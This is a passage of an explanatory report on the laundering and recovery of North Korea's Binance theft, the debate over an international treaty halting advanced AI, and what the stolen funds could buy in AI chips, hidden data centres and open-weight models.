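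THORChain's defenders distinguish between halting everything and blocking particular people. THORChain said that the halt in May protected the system and that it had never blacklisted even its own hacker. The distinction matters because a service that blocks one list of addresses can block others, and governments will also ask it to block people who are not thieves. The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker, because THORChain's operators run a shared exchange and earn fees from each swap. In the two days after the Bitget theft, THORChain handled 678 million dollars of trades and took in almost 1.2 million, when its usual volume was 20 to 60 million a day. In 2022, by contrast, the operators of BNB Chain, a blockchain linked to Binance, halted it during a theft of about 600 million dollars and kept the thief from extracting most of the money.

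It is less certain that a block would have achieved much. The hackers were using more than 20,000 wallets within eight days, so the FBI's list of 628 addresses would have gone out of date very quickly, and operators would have needed constant updates. Three other services, Relay, Chainflip and Symbiosis, carried about 96 million dollars from Tron in the first two days, more than twice THORChain's share. If THORChain alone had refused, the thieves would probably have paid more to move the money and moved it more slowly.

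The FBI's request was not an order, and the government has few ways to force such a service to comply. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that mixes users' coins. A US appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not treat unchangeable software as somebody's property, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions the next year. Elliptic found that about $15 million of the Binance money had entered Tornado Cash since 8 November. The ruling protects THORChain less because its operators can be identified and can change its software, but many of them may live outside the United States.

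### From frozen to returned

Freezing stolen coins stops the thief from spending them but does not return them to their owner. On 12 November the Justice Department announced that a court had authorised it to seize or restrain more than 1.2 billion dollars of the frozen coins (The Korea Times, *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen*, 2026). On 23 November the department filed a claim to permanently forfeit over 1.1 billion dollars in USDC (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). This is a civil claim against the money, so prosecutors do not have to catch or convict a hacker. A judge then decides who has a legitimate right to the funds (The Korea Times, *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency*, 2026). The most likely claimant is Binance, which has replaced nearly all the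 stolen coins from its own reserves.

The Justice Department also said that the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return over 2.9 billion dollars, according to its statement in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. Almost all of this money was still frozen, though some news sites described it as recovered. The 2.9 billion includes the 1.1 billion in the forfeiture claim.

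Binance is pursuing the money through a second court, in Abu Dhabi, where its main regulator is based. The court granted it a worldwide freezing order for 6.5 billion dollars, but the order cannot stop transfers from the hackers' own wallets. Other orders require companies such as Circle to keep frozen the coins they have identified. The court was due to consider on 1 December whether 18 companies should hand over what they had frozen.

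Binance received the first money back on 2 December, when BitGo, which issues World Liberty Financial's stablecoin USD1, moved $27.8 million of the coin from a hacker's wallet to Binance (Jeong, *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*). The token's program lets the issuer move frozen coins without the holder's consent. The payment was about 1 percent of the frozen money. How soon Binance is repaid makes no difference to North Korea, because the thieves lost the use of the coins when the issuers froze them.

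### What North Korea could finally spend

The thieves kept about 3.5 billion dollars, going by Elliptic's total of 6.43 billion minus the 2.9 billion that the Justice Department counts as stopped. Further freezes, the cost of swaps and brokers, and a fall in coin prices could reduce that sum before North Korea can spend it. The table shows a low and a high case in billions of dollars, with prices held constant.

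| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Starting sum | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Lost to further freezes and seizures | 20% | none |
| Lost to swaps, mixers and brokers | 40% | 15% |
| Left to spend | about 1.5 | about 3.0 |

The low case starts from the money Elliptic could still see in linked wallets on 6 November, so it treats the missing 470 million dollars as lost. It then assumes that the authorities stop another fifth. That would be far better than after Bybit, but it is possible because brokers usually want USDT, which gives Tether another chance to freeze the money near the end of the laundering chain.

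The percentages for swaps and brokers are assumptions based on little evidence. The hackers lost about 12 percent to fees and poor exchange rates on their early THORChain swaps, which they made in a hurry. The stolen bitcoin needed no swap, so the average cost could be lower, and the 15 percent in the high case leaves some room for commissions. The low case uses 40 percent, assuming that brokers charge heavily for coins from such a famous theft. The high case also requires the hackers to find buyers for $3 billion, nearly a fifth of what Chainalysis estimates Chinese-language networks laundered for all their customers in 2025.

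Coin prices could matter more than any of these costs, because most of the remaining money is in bitcoin and ether. A 30 percent fall would cut the low case to about 1 billion dollars, and a 30 percent rise would lift the high case to about 3.9 billion.

Even the low case is about three times North Korea's recorded exports for 2025, and would pay for nearly seven months of imports at that year's recorded level. The high case would pay for more than a year. But little of the money is likely to have been available by early December. After the Bybit theft, the hackers needed ten days to exchange 499,000 ether and several months to turn the proceeds into cash. None of the funds in the nine largest Ethereum wallets from the Binance theft had moved by 9 November. The hackers can wait because they pay no fees on coins they don't move, but prices could fall, and investigators gain time to identify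 more of their wallets.

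## 2023 to 2026: North Korea in the debate over halting advanced AI

Supporters of an agreement to halt advanced AI cite North Korea to show that the world can punish a state that builds a forbidden technology. Opponents reply that North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

The argument predates any full treaty text. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a week of debate on pausing AI. Rob Bensinger's contribution, *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), supported a pause through "a multilateral agreement centered on countries and international corporations". When sceptics ask what would stop Iran, Russia or North Korea from carrying on alone, supporters often answer that none of the three makes advanced AI chips or is close to the front of the field. On this view, governments could put off dealing with such states for another decade.

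### What a halt would require of non-parties

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a full draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions.

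Member states would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They would keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in buildings that inspectors can enter. They would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. People could keep using existing AI systems.

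A version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Under this version, members would normally refuse to sell non-parties any AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-parties. Members would forbid their own people and firms to fund, host or teach banned research anywhere in the world, which works like primary sanctions. A state that joined would get supervised use of the coalition's computers, and poorer members would get technical help and have part of their costs covered.

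If a state persisted, members would turn to trade restrictions, limits on its assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on the AI project, seizure of chips and military strikes on the hardware. These would require credible evidence, and members would have to say publicly what would make them stop. In an emergency, they could skip the earlier measures. Members promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a non-party would not have made that promise.

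### North Korea as a model of enforcement

MIRI calls North Korea and Iran "good historical examples" of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology. In its account, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and suffered crippling sanctions. Iran stayed in the treaty but tried to develop weapons, so countries that feared the result repeatedly sabotaged its program. MIRI says the AI case would be similar in many ways but not all, and doesn't claim to know which methods governments would use.

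These examples support different parts of MIRI's plan. North Korea faced sanctions without military attack and now has about 60 warheads. Iran faced sanctions, sabotage and, in June 2025, an American strike, and had no bomb that year. Two cases can't show that force explains the difference, particularly since Iran also let inspectors in and accepted limits under the 2015 nuclear deal. But North Korea's record gives no reason to expect sanctions alone to be enough, so the plan depends heavily on the threat of sabotage and strikes.

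That threat is weakest against a state that can strike back. The United States decided against bombing Yongbyon in 1994, when North Korea had enough plutonium for a few bombs at most. Any government that bombed a North Korean data centre today would risk nuclear retaliation.

The North Korean case better supports the inducements MIRI proposes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the country "a prominent test case" for enforcing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which rewards members with help in civilian nuclear power. North Korea received promises of power stations before it joined the treaty in 1985 and before it froze its Yongbyon reactor in 1994. Neither commitment lasted, but the freeze held for eight years.

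*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, makes a different argument, that even North Korea would not want a technology certain to kill its own leaders. According to the page, North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear war, and leaders who saw superintelligence the same way would sign a treaty out of fear for their own lives. The page concedes that some state might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Even then, it argues, a leader would hesitate to defy an alliance of major powers that all believed their own survival was at stake.

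One weakness of the comparison is that North Korea built nuclear weapons, even though it has not used them. A leader knows that launching a nuclear missile would bring retaliation within the hour, but ordering a larger AI training run carries no such obvious danger, and he may think his engineers can stop in time.

The argument also holds only if governments are far more certain of disaster than most experts are. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and argue that even this would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most saw less. A government that accepted those estimates would face a risk much closer to the 5 percent gamble than to certain death. A 10 percent risk may persuade the United States and China to stop but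 still leave a poor, threatened state willing to take the chance.

Other supporters point out that North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon almost 21 years after joining the treaty, although its government badly wanted a bomb. They take this as a sign that the treaty achieved something.

Only part of the delay can be credited to diplomacy with any confidence. The first years were slow because North Korea had only one small reactor, which the treaty did not interrupt. The clearest delay came from the freeze that began in 1994. The treaty helped bring about that freeze, because without its inspections nobody could have shown that North Korea's declaration was false. UN sanctions played no part in those 21 years because they came after the test.

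### The case against the nuclear comparison

Critics of an AI treaty modelled on nuclear agreements often start by granting that those agreements worked fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. By 2025 there were nine, and about a dozen other states had seriously pursued the bomb and given up. However, an AI halt would have failed if it let nine states build superintelligence.

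Supporters accept this standard. MIRI says that a single reckless project outside the agreement could cancel out the caution of every member. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that ten states stay outside a halt and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reaching superintelligence during the halt. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. To lower that to about 18 percent, the coalition would have to cut each state's chance to 2 percent. A policy can therefore work against almost every state and still fail.

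The critics also point out that AI can make money. Nobody gets rich from building a nuclear warhead, so only governments and perhaps terrorists try, whereas companies already spend heavily on advanced AI. The critics compare AI to illegal drugs, which smugglers get even into prisons because buyers will pay. Defenders of a treaty reply that a state could not openly sell the services of an illegal AI, so much of the commercial reward would disappear. That reply is weaker for a government that wants AI for its army or hackers, who can use it in secret.

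A cheater also gains more when everyone else complies. If two countries agree to keep 1,000 warheads each, secretly building 800 more changes little, but if they agree to keep none, the same 800 may let one dominate the other. By the same reasoning, the better an AI halt works, the more a state would gain by being the only one to break it.

But cheating brings this gain only if the cheater can control what it builds. A government that knew superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, would gain nothing by racing ahead alone. One that believed, rightly or wrongly, that it could control superintelligence would be enormously tempted to cheat. So the dispute about incentives depends mostly on what governments would come to believe about AI, and North Korea's history offers little evidence about that.

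Another objection is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty required very little of its main enforcers, since it let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them. An AI halt would require the United States and China to stop work in which they lead the world. This is a strong reason to doubt that they would agree to a halt, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could be enforced against a country like North Korea. Even if the great powers distrusted each other, they would all prefer that smaller states not get superintelligence.

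*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of these works object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect, and is built by private companies, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz answers that the comparison is still useful when it shows that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The nuclear case can help identify the weak points of a halt to advanced AI, even if it can't be used to predict whether a halt would succeed.

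### From one evader to a failed halt

The pessimistic argument is that North Korea's success shows determined states can evade sanctions, and that an AI halt would therefore fail. The North Korean case alone is not enough to support either inference.

North Korea built its first bomb before the UN sanctions began, after inspections and the 1994 deal failed to stop it. Sanctions evasion mattered later, when North Korea was building long-range missiles and enriching uranium, and by then it had a nuclear weapon to protect it. The case therefore shows that sanctions did not stop a nuclear-armed state from expanding its arsenal. It is much weaker evidence about sanctions on a state that has not yet got what it wants.

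North Korea's success is weak evidence about determined states in general. It had its own uranium, a government able to push the costs onto its people, and a neighbour that would not let it collapse. Libya, which also bought from A. Q. Khan, gave up its program. Looking only at states that came under sanctions also leaves out those that the threat of sanctions deterred, as the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues.

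Chinese brokers and banks kept North Korea supplied, but under an AI halt China would be one of the coalition's two leaders. Its membership alone would give little assurance that Chinese companies would comply, since China also voted for the UN sanctions that some of them went on breaking.

Supporters of a halt expect China to enforce it much more strictly than it enforced sanctions on North Korea, because Chinese leaders would fear for their own lives. North Korea's history doesn't show whether they are right, since nobody in Beijing thought that North Korean warheads would kill everyone in China. Anyone who doubts that Chinese leaders would ever believe this about AI has good reason to expect China to vote for strict rules and enforce them loosely, as it did with North Korea.

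An AI halt could still work even if determined states could evade sanctions. A state breaking the halt would still need chips, which are harder to obtain than money or most of what North Korea smuggled. Other governments would also have to refrain from using force, which sceptics expect them to do. Sceptics see a pattern in which leaders make the strongest possible threats, back down partway and declare success, and they argue that an AI treaty would require repeated sacrifices to act against nuclear-armed states.

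North Korea's record fits the sceptics' description, but the governments that chose not to attack North Korea thought they could live with its bomb. They might act differently if they thought a foreign AI project would be fatal, though they would have to reach that conclusion before anyone had seen the danger.

The optimistic inference is no safer. The fact that the nuclear regime held the number of nuclear states to nine does not show that an AI regime could keep every state from building advanced AI.

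Some opponents go further and argue that a halt some developers could evade would be worse than none, because the most careful would obey it while the least careful carried on. They cite the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, which breached a treaty in force since 1975, employed tens of thousands of people and continued until the early 1990s, mostly undetected by Western intelligence. MIRI concedes that partial adoption would let the reckless race ahead while the responsible slowed down. The danger depends on how far behind the evader starts. A rival six months behind the leaders could overtake them during a pause, but a state with few chips and researchers might need many years, and others could interfere in the meantime.

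### How much time is enough

Many supporters would accept a halt that eventually broke down, if it gave researchers enough time to learn how to make advanced AI safe. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also fall short, and they want an agreement that could last for decades. According to Yudkowsky and Soares's website, more than eighty years have passed since the first atomic bomb, and delaying superintelligence for that long "might well be enough".

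Scher and colleagues estimate that partial halts would delay advanced AI for much less time. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Some defenders of a treaty put that second delay at a decade or more, since another state would have to hire the scientists, buy the chips and run the project for years without anyone interfering. Which estimate is closer depends largely on whether such a state could get chips.

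For that reason, some proposals focus on breakout time, the time a state would need to reach a forbidden capability once it started breaking the rules. The term comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 deal with Iran was designed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. The table compares that margin with figures from several writings on AI. These figures measure different things, so the longest is not necessarily the safest.

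| Source | Margin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | At least 1 year | Time Iran would need to get a bomb |
| Scher and colleagues | Possibly short while chips exist; a decade or more if all were scrapped | Time a state would need to build the computing infrastructure for superintelligence |
| Finke | 4 months | Notice a member must give before it leaves |
| Gan | 6.89 months | Shortest response time at which a pause between two rivals holds, in an illustrative model |
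| A proposal of September 2026 based on the Iran deal | 2 to 3 years | Time from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI |

Choosing between the two cases that Scher and colleagues describe means trading safety against political support. Scrapping all AI chips and the factories that make them would give governments a much longer warning. But people would lose the AI they already use, and the team doubts that governments would agree. Its draft therefore keeps the chips and relies on inspection.

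Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, starts from a case close to North Korea's, in which a non-party that had been far behind gets enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and begins building a data centre. Members need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of the non-party. The fastest completed data centre of this kind took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one of the largest size would take 12 months, so Finke recommends a notice period of four months.

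The draft treaty on Yudkowsky and Soares's website requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year, the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or have them destroyed, which is meant to stop it from racing ahead. North Korea's example shows that such a clause may achieve little on its own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea left at once in 2003, claiming that it had already served the notice in 1993. Finke notes that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal, which has made no practical difference to the weapons program. A government that expels inspectors is unlikely to hand over its chips when it withdraws.

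A margin that is long enough when an agreement begins may later be too short. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, so their computing capacity doubles every six months. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing capacity. After two years, each country has 16 times its original capacity and can do research about four times as fast.

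The country behind would therefore need less and less time to reach the leader's frozen level in secret, falling from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later. The time falls to about half rather than a quarter because the follower also learns from the leader's existing work, and extra chips don't speed up that learning. As the time shrinks, each country has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other. Once it falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9 of the pause, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them. The agreement could last to month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but could never start if it cost twice as much. Verified safety research by both countries would extend the agreement to month 25.5.

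All of these dates fall well before the end of the five-year pause in Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test. Gan presents the numbers as illustrative, and the model describes two close rivals rather than a country as far behind as North Korea. A country outside the agreement that could not buy chips would not double its computing capacity every six months. Still, the model suggests that a halt that let chips pile up would leave its members less and less time to react.

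Better algorithms would also shorten the margin. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, the same AI would need roughly 59,000 times less computing, and a non-party could train it with far fewer chips than it would need today. The amount of plutonium in a bomb did not shrink like that during North Korea's 21 years in and out of the treaty. Algorithmic progress is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as chips. MIRI expects that a state with little computing power would need many years of its own research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

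The September 2026 proposal sets the longest target because such forecasts are so uncertain. If governments aim for a three-year margin and are badly wrong, they may still have a year, whereas a one-year margin could shrink to four months. The authority in charge could lengthen the margin by allowing fewer chips or less capable models, and would lower the limits if someone leaked a better training method. But the proposal also assumes that AI is only a year or two from being able to improve itself without human help, so to get a margin of two or three years, governments would probably have to destroy the most capable existing models, including GPT-6, which would be much harder to agree on than a freeze.

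North Korea needed only months to turn its spent fuel into bomb material, because the 1994 deal had left the fuel at Yongbyon, under inspection. More than three and a half years passed between its withdrawal from the treaty and its first test, and other governments spent most of that time on talks. The MIRI draft would likewise leave AI chips under inspection in the countries that own them, so its safety would depend on how quickly other governments acted if the inspectors had to leave.

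## What the stolen money could buy in AI

North Korea can probably spend between 1.5 and 3 billion dollars of the Binance money. That is less than a tenth of the price of one large AI data centre, but at least twice the price of a chip cluster small enough to hide. Just adapting a model that someone else has published would cost a tiny fraction of that money.

### Matching the leading firms

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend 720 to 740 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In the third quarter they spent more than 210 billion dollars, or about 2.3 billion a day. North Korea's spendable proceeds would cover 16 to 32 hours of this spending.

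Those totals also cover warehouses and ordinary cloud services, so the price of a single site is a fairer comparison. Companies describe large data centres by the electrical power of their equipment, and the biggest have reached about one gigawatt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *The finances of AI* that a typical one-gigawatt site costs 38 billion dollars up front and 0.9 billion a year to run. Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer, expects a site of that size filled with Nvidia's newest chips to cost up to 47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Even 38 billion is 13 to 25 times what North Korea could spend. Epoch AI estimates the cost at about 8.5 billion dollars a year when spread over the life of the equipment, which is nearly a third of North Korea's GDP.

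A single training run looks much cheaper. The most expensive ones cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. But that figure covers only the part of the chips' working life that the run uses. Suppose a company buys 4 billion dollars' worth of chips that last four years and trains a model on them for three months. The run uses a sixteenth of the chips' working life, so it costs 250 million dollars, and the company can then use the chips for something else. A smaller company could rent the same chips for three months. A state that no cloud provider will knowingly serve has to buy them for the full 4 billion dollars.

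The leading firms rely on investors and lenders to pay for some of this. In June 2026 the capital spending of five large American technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes AI developers' plans for projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. North Korea has no lenders to cover such a gap, so exclusion from world finance hurts it most in paying for AI.

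A few years ago, theft on North Korea's scale would have covered a much larger share of a leading AI developer's computing costs. Anthropic spent 433 million dollars on computing in 2023, about half of what North Korean hackers stole that year. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly 10 billion, more than TRM Labs thinks the hackers stole in all of 2026, including the Binance theft.

A halt would stop that gap from widening. The computing power used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, but it would stay fixed under a halt. Still, at the 2025 rate of theft, about 2 billion dollars a year, North Korea would need 19 years to steal the price of one gigawatt site, even with no laundering losses and no other spending. The site would also be visible in satellite pictures, which Epoch AI uses to estimate a site's capacity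 by measuring its cooling equipment, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

### A cluster small enough to hide

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, examine how small a data centre would have to be for the enforcers of an AI treaty to miss it. They conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody was trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

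Heat makes a large cluster of AI chips conspicuous. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, and the economical way to remove it is with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks odd. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, the installation fits inside a 12-metre container.

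The evidence for the exact figure is thin and comes mainly from one program that sorts satellite images. In its sample, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may detect smaller sites, but a state trying to hide its chips might also manage to hide larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

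The threshold is a level of power use, and newer chips do more computing per watt. Colossus 2, a site of about one gigawatt in Tennessee, was expected to hold the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, or about 0.7 kilowatts for each. At that efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 14,000 H100-equivalents, so the amount of computing a state can hide will grow as chips improve.

A data centre would be easier to hide in North Korea than elsewhere in some ways, but harder in others. Outsiders can't fly over the country or ask its electricity company for records, as they could elsewhere, and it has long experience of building underground. But satellites can photograph the country without its permission, analysts have studied its industrial sites for decades, and it has far fewer large, heavily cooled buildings for a data centre to blend in with.

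The chips would be the largest cost. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists sales of smuggled Nvidia chips in China. Those sales imply that three dealers who handled between about 2,000 and 4,800 chips charged roughly 48,000 to 51,500 dollars per H100-equivalent. In mid-2025, when buyers had moved to newer chips, they paid about a billion dollars for some 44,000 H100-equivalents, or about 23,000 dollars each. At these prices, 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost 230 to 515 million dollars.

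The building, cooling and electrical equipment come to about 14 billion dollars per gigawatt at American prices, so 10 megawatts would cost about 140 million. North Korea would pay its builders in its own currency, and its foreign bill might be well below that. For power, Epoch AI's model adds 14 percent for cooling and other overheads and assumes an average load of 71 percent:

10 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 71,000 megawatt-hours a year

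At the American industrial price of 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about 6 million dollars. The total for the first year is between 375 and 660 million dollars, or 13 to 44 percent of what North Korea could spend from the Binance theft. If it spent everything, it could buy and house between 23,000 and 80,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a country could hide that many. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million.

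An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that, a plausible rate for a well-run cluster, ten thousand H100s would do about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day. The table shows how long they would take to reach the limits in published treaty proposals, most of which Koopmanschap and Barten collected.

| Size of training run | Operations | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
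| MIRI's proposed limit | 10^24 | 3 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | 12 days |
| Limit in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | 29 days |
| Limit in two other proposals | 10^27 | about 8 years |

So a hidden cluster of this size could break the strictest proposals within days but would have no realistic chance of breaking the loosest. That could change if the operations needed to reach a given level of ability keep falling threefold a year, as they have until now. A model that takes 10^27 operations today would then take about 3.7 × 10^25 in three years, and the same cluster could train it in 107 days.

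A halt would make chips harder for North Korea to buy, because members would track each new chip from the factory to an inspected building, and because China, where a North Korean buyer would look first, would be one of the enforcers. MIRI also expects the number of chips outside the agreement to shrink as they wear out. But a halt would also leave many companies with expensive chips they could no longer use as they liked, and some might quietly sell a few before inspectors arrived. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to a company. Many of the rest belong to smaller known firms, but something like a million may have no identifiable owner.

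### Adapting published models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Anyone can download these open-weight models, run them and retrain them for a particular purpose. Estimates from 2024 and 2025 put the best open-weight models about three months to a year behind the best closed ones.

Using them takes little computing power. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters, and would cost 370,000 to 820,000 dollars at Chinese black-market prices. Retraining takes more. MIRI's draft would cap further training of an existing model at 10^23 operations, which a hundred H100s could perform in about a month. The hundred chips would cost 2.3 to 5.2 million dollars and fit inside the 12-metre container.

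The cost of running AI models is falling quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. At that rate, work that cost 1,000 dollars would cost 100 to 200 a year later, and 10 to 40 the year after that. According to the paper, much of the recent progress on difficult tests came from using more expensive models, so the cheap option only matches what the best models could do a year earlier. That would be enough for many of North Korea's purposes, such as helping hackers write convincing messages in good English or read a target's code.

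North Korea could get a model before its publication if its hackers stole the weights. AI developers guard unpublished weights much more closely than exchanges guard a supplier's laptop, or at least they should, but they have to plan for intruders like the group that spent months moving between Binance engineers' computers. The theft would give the state a leading model without having to train one. It would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than a company that serves millions of customers needs.

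A halt could do little about models already published, because nobody can recall copies from other people's computers. It would cut off the supply of new ones, since MIRI's draft bans both large training runs and research that makes AI more capable. A state that relies on models others publish would keep the ones it had when the halt began, but would have to make any further progress by itself.

### North Korea's electricity and researchers

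According to South Korean statistics, the North generated about 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year in the early 2020s, roughly 4 percent of what the South did. By the arithmetic above, a 10-megawatt cluster would use about 0.3 percent of the North's electricity, and a one-gigawatt site about 28 percent. The state already supplies arms factories before anyone else, so it could easily spare enough for the cluster, but it could not power the larger site without shutting down much of the rest of the country.

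For the small cluster, the reliability of the power supply is a bigger problem than the quantity. North Korea's hydropower output falls in dry years and in winter, and its grid is known for blackouts and unstable voltage. A training run spread over thousands of chips has to restart from its last saved copy when part of the cluster loses power. The operators would need their own generators or batteries, which would require diesel, which the UN caps, or more imported equipment.

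North Korea set up an AI research institute in 2013. Writing for 38 North in 2024, Hyuk Kim surveyed North Korean publications and found research on checking whether people were wearing masks properly, on reactor safety and on war games in which a program learns by playing. Some of the researchers had published with colleagues in China. In 2025 Kim Jong Un watched tests of attack drones that state media said used AI, and called the technology a top priority for the armed forces. Daily NK reported the same year that military intelligence was setting up a centre for AI-assisted hacking, though it relied on unnamed sources.

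All of this is on a small scale, and there is no public evidence that North Korea owns a large cluster of AI chips. Its hackers and IT workers show that it can train good programmers, and those who work for foreign companies use current tools every day. Probably few of them have run a training job on thousands of chips. Much of the skill is in keeping the machines working together, which people mostly learn at the few companies that run such jobs. MIRI worries that researchers would take this knowledge to states outside a halt. North Korea is a less likely destination than almost anywhere else, but it could hire people without revealing whom they work for, just as its own workers hide their nationality from their employers.

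### The three cases against the proceeds

The table uses 1.5 to 3 billion dollars as the amount North Korea could spend. The staff entries and the times for the two smaller cases are rough judgements.

| | One-gigawatt data centre | Hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents | Adapting an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 38–47 billion dollars | 375–660 million in the first year | 0.4–5 million |
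| Compared with proceeds | 13 to 31 times as much | 13 to 44 percent | Less than half a percent |
| Chips | About 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 16 to 100 |
| Power | About 28 percent of national generation | About 0.3 percent | Negligible |
| Skilled staff | Thousands | Probably a few hundred, with experience that few North Koreans have | A few dozen good programmers |
| Time | About 2 years in the United States | Perhaps 1 to 2 years, mostly to buy the chips | Weeks or months |

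North Korea cannot afford the first case, and little prevents the third. It has the money and electricity for the second, but the obstacle is getting the chips into the country without anyone stopping the shipments or finding the site.

More money would help North Korea get around chip export controls only up to a point. If it spent all of its proceeds on 10,000 H100-equivalents and a building to house them, it could offer between $136,000 and $286,000 for each chip. Controls would have to raise the black-market price to between six and twelve times its mid-2025 level before price alone stopped the purchase. Kim would probably give up sooner, because the same dollars pay for fuel, food and missile parts. Large orders also attract attention, which paying more can't prevent. A $120 million purchase that a Chinese broker arranged for an electrical appliance company was large enough that Nvidia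 sent staff to check that the machines had been installed.

### Where the chips come from

Very few companies can do each step of making an AI chip. Nvidia and a few other firms, most of them American, design the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the advanced ones. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and makes up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

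Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new chip, or stop production if they had to, since only a handful of factories are involved. They considered only whether this is technically possible, not law, commerce or sovereignty, where the record so far is poor. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered.

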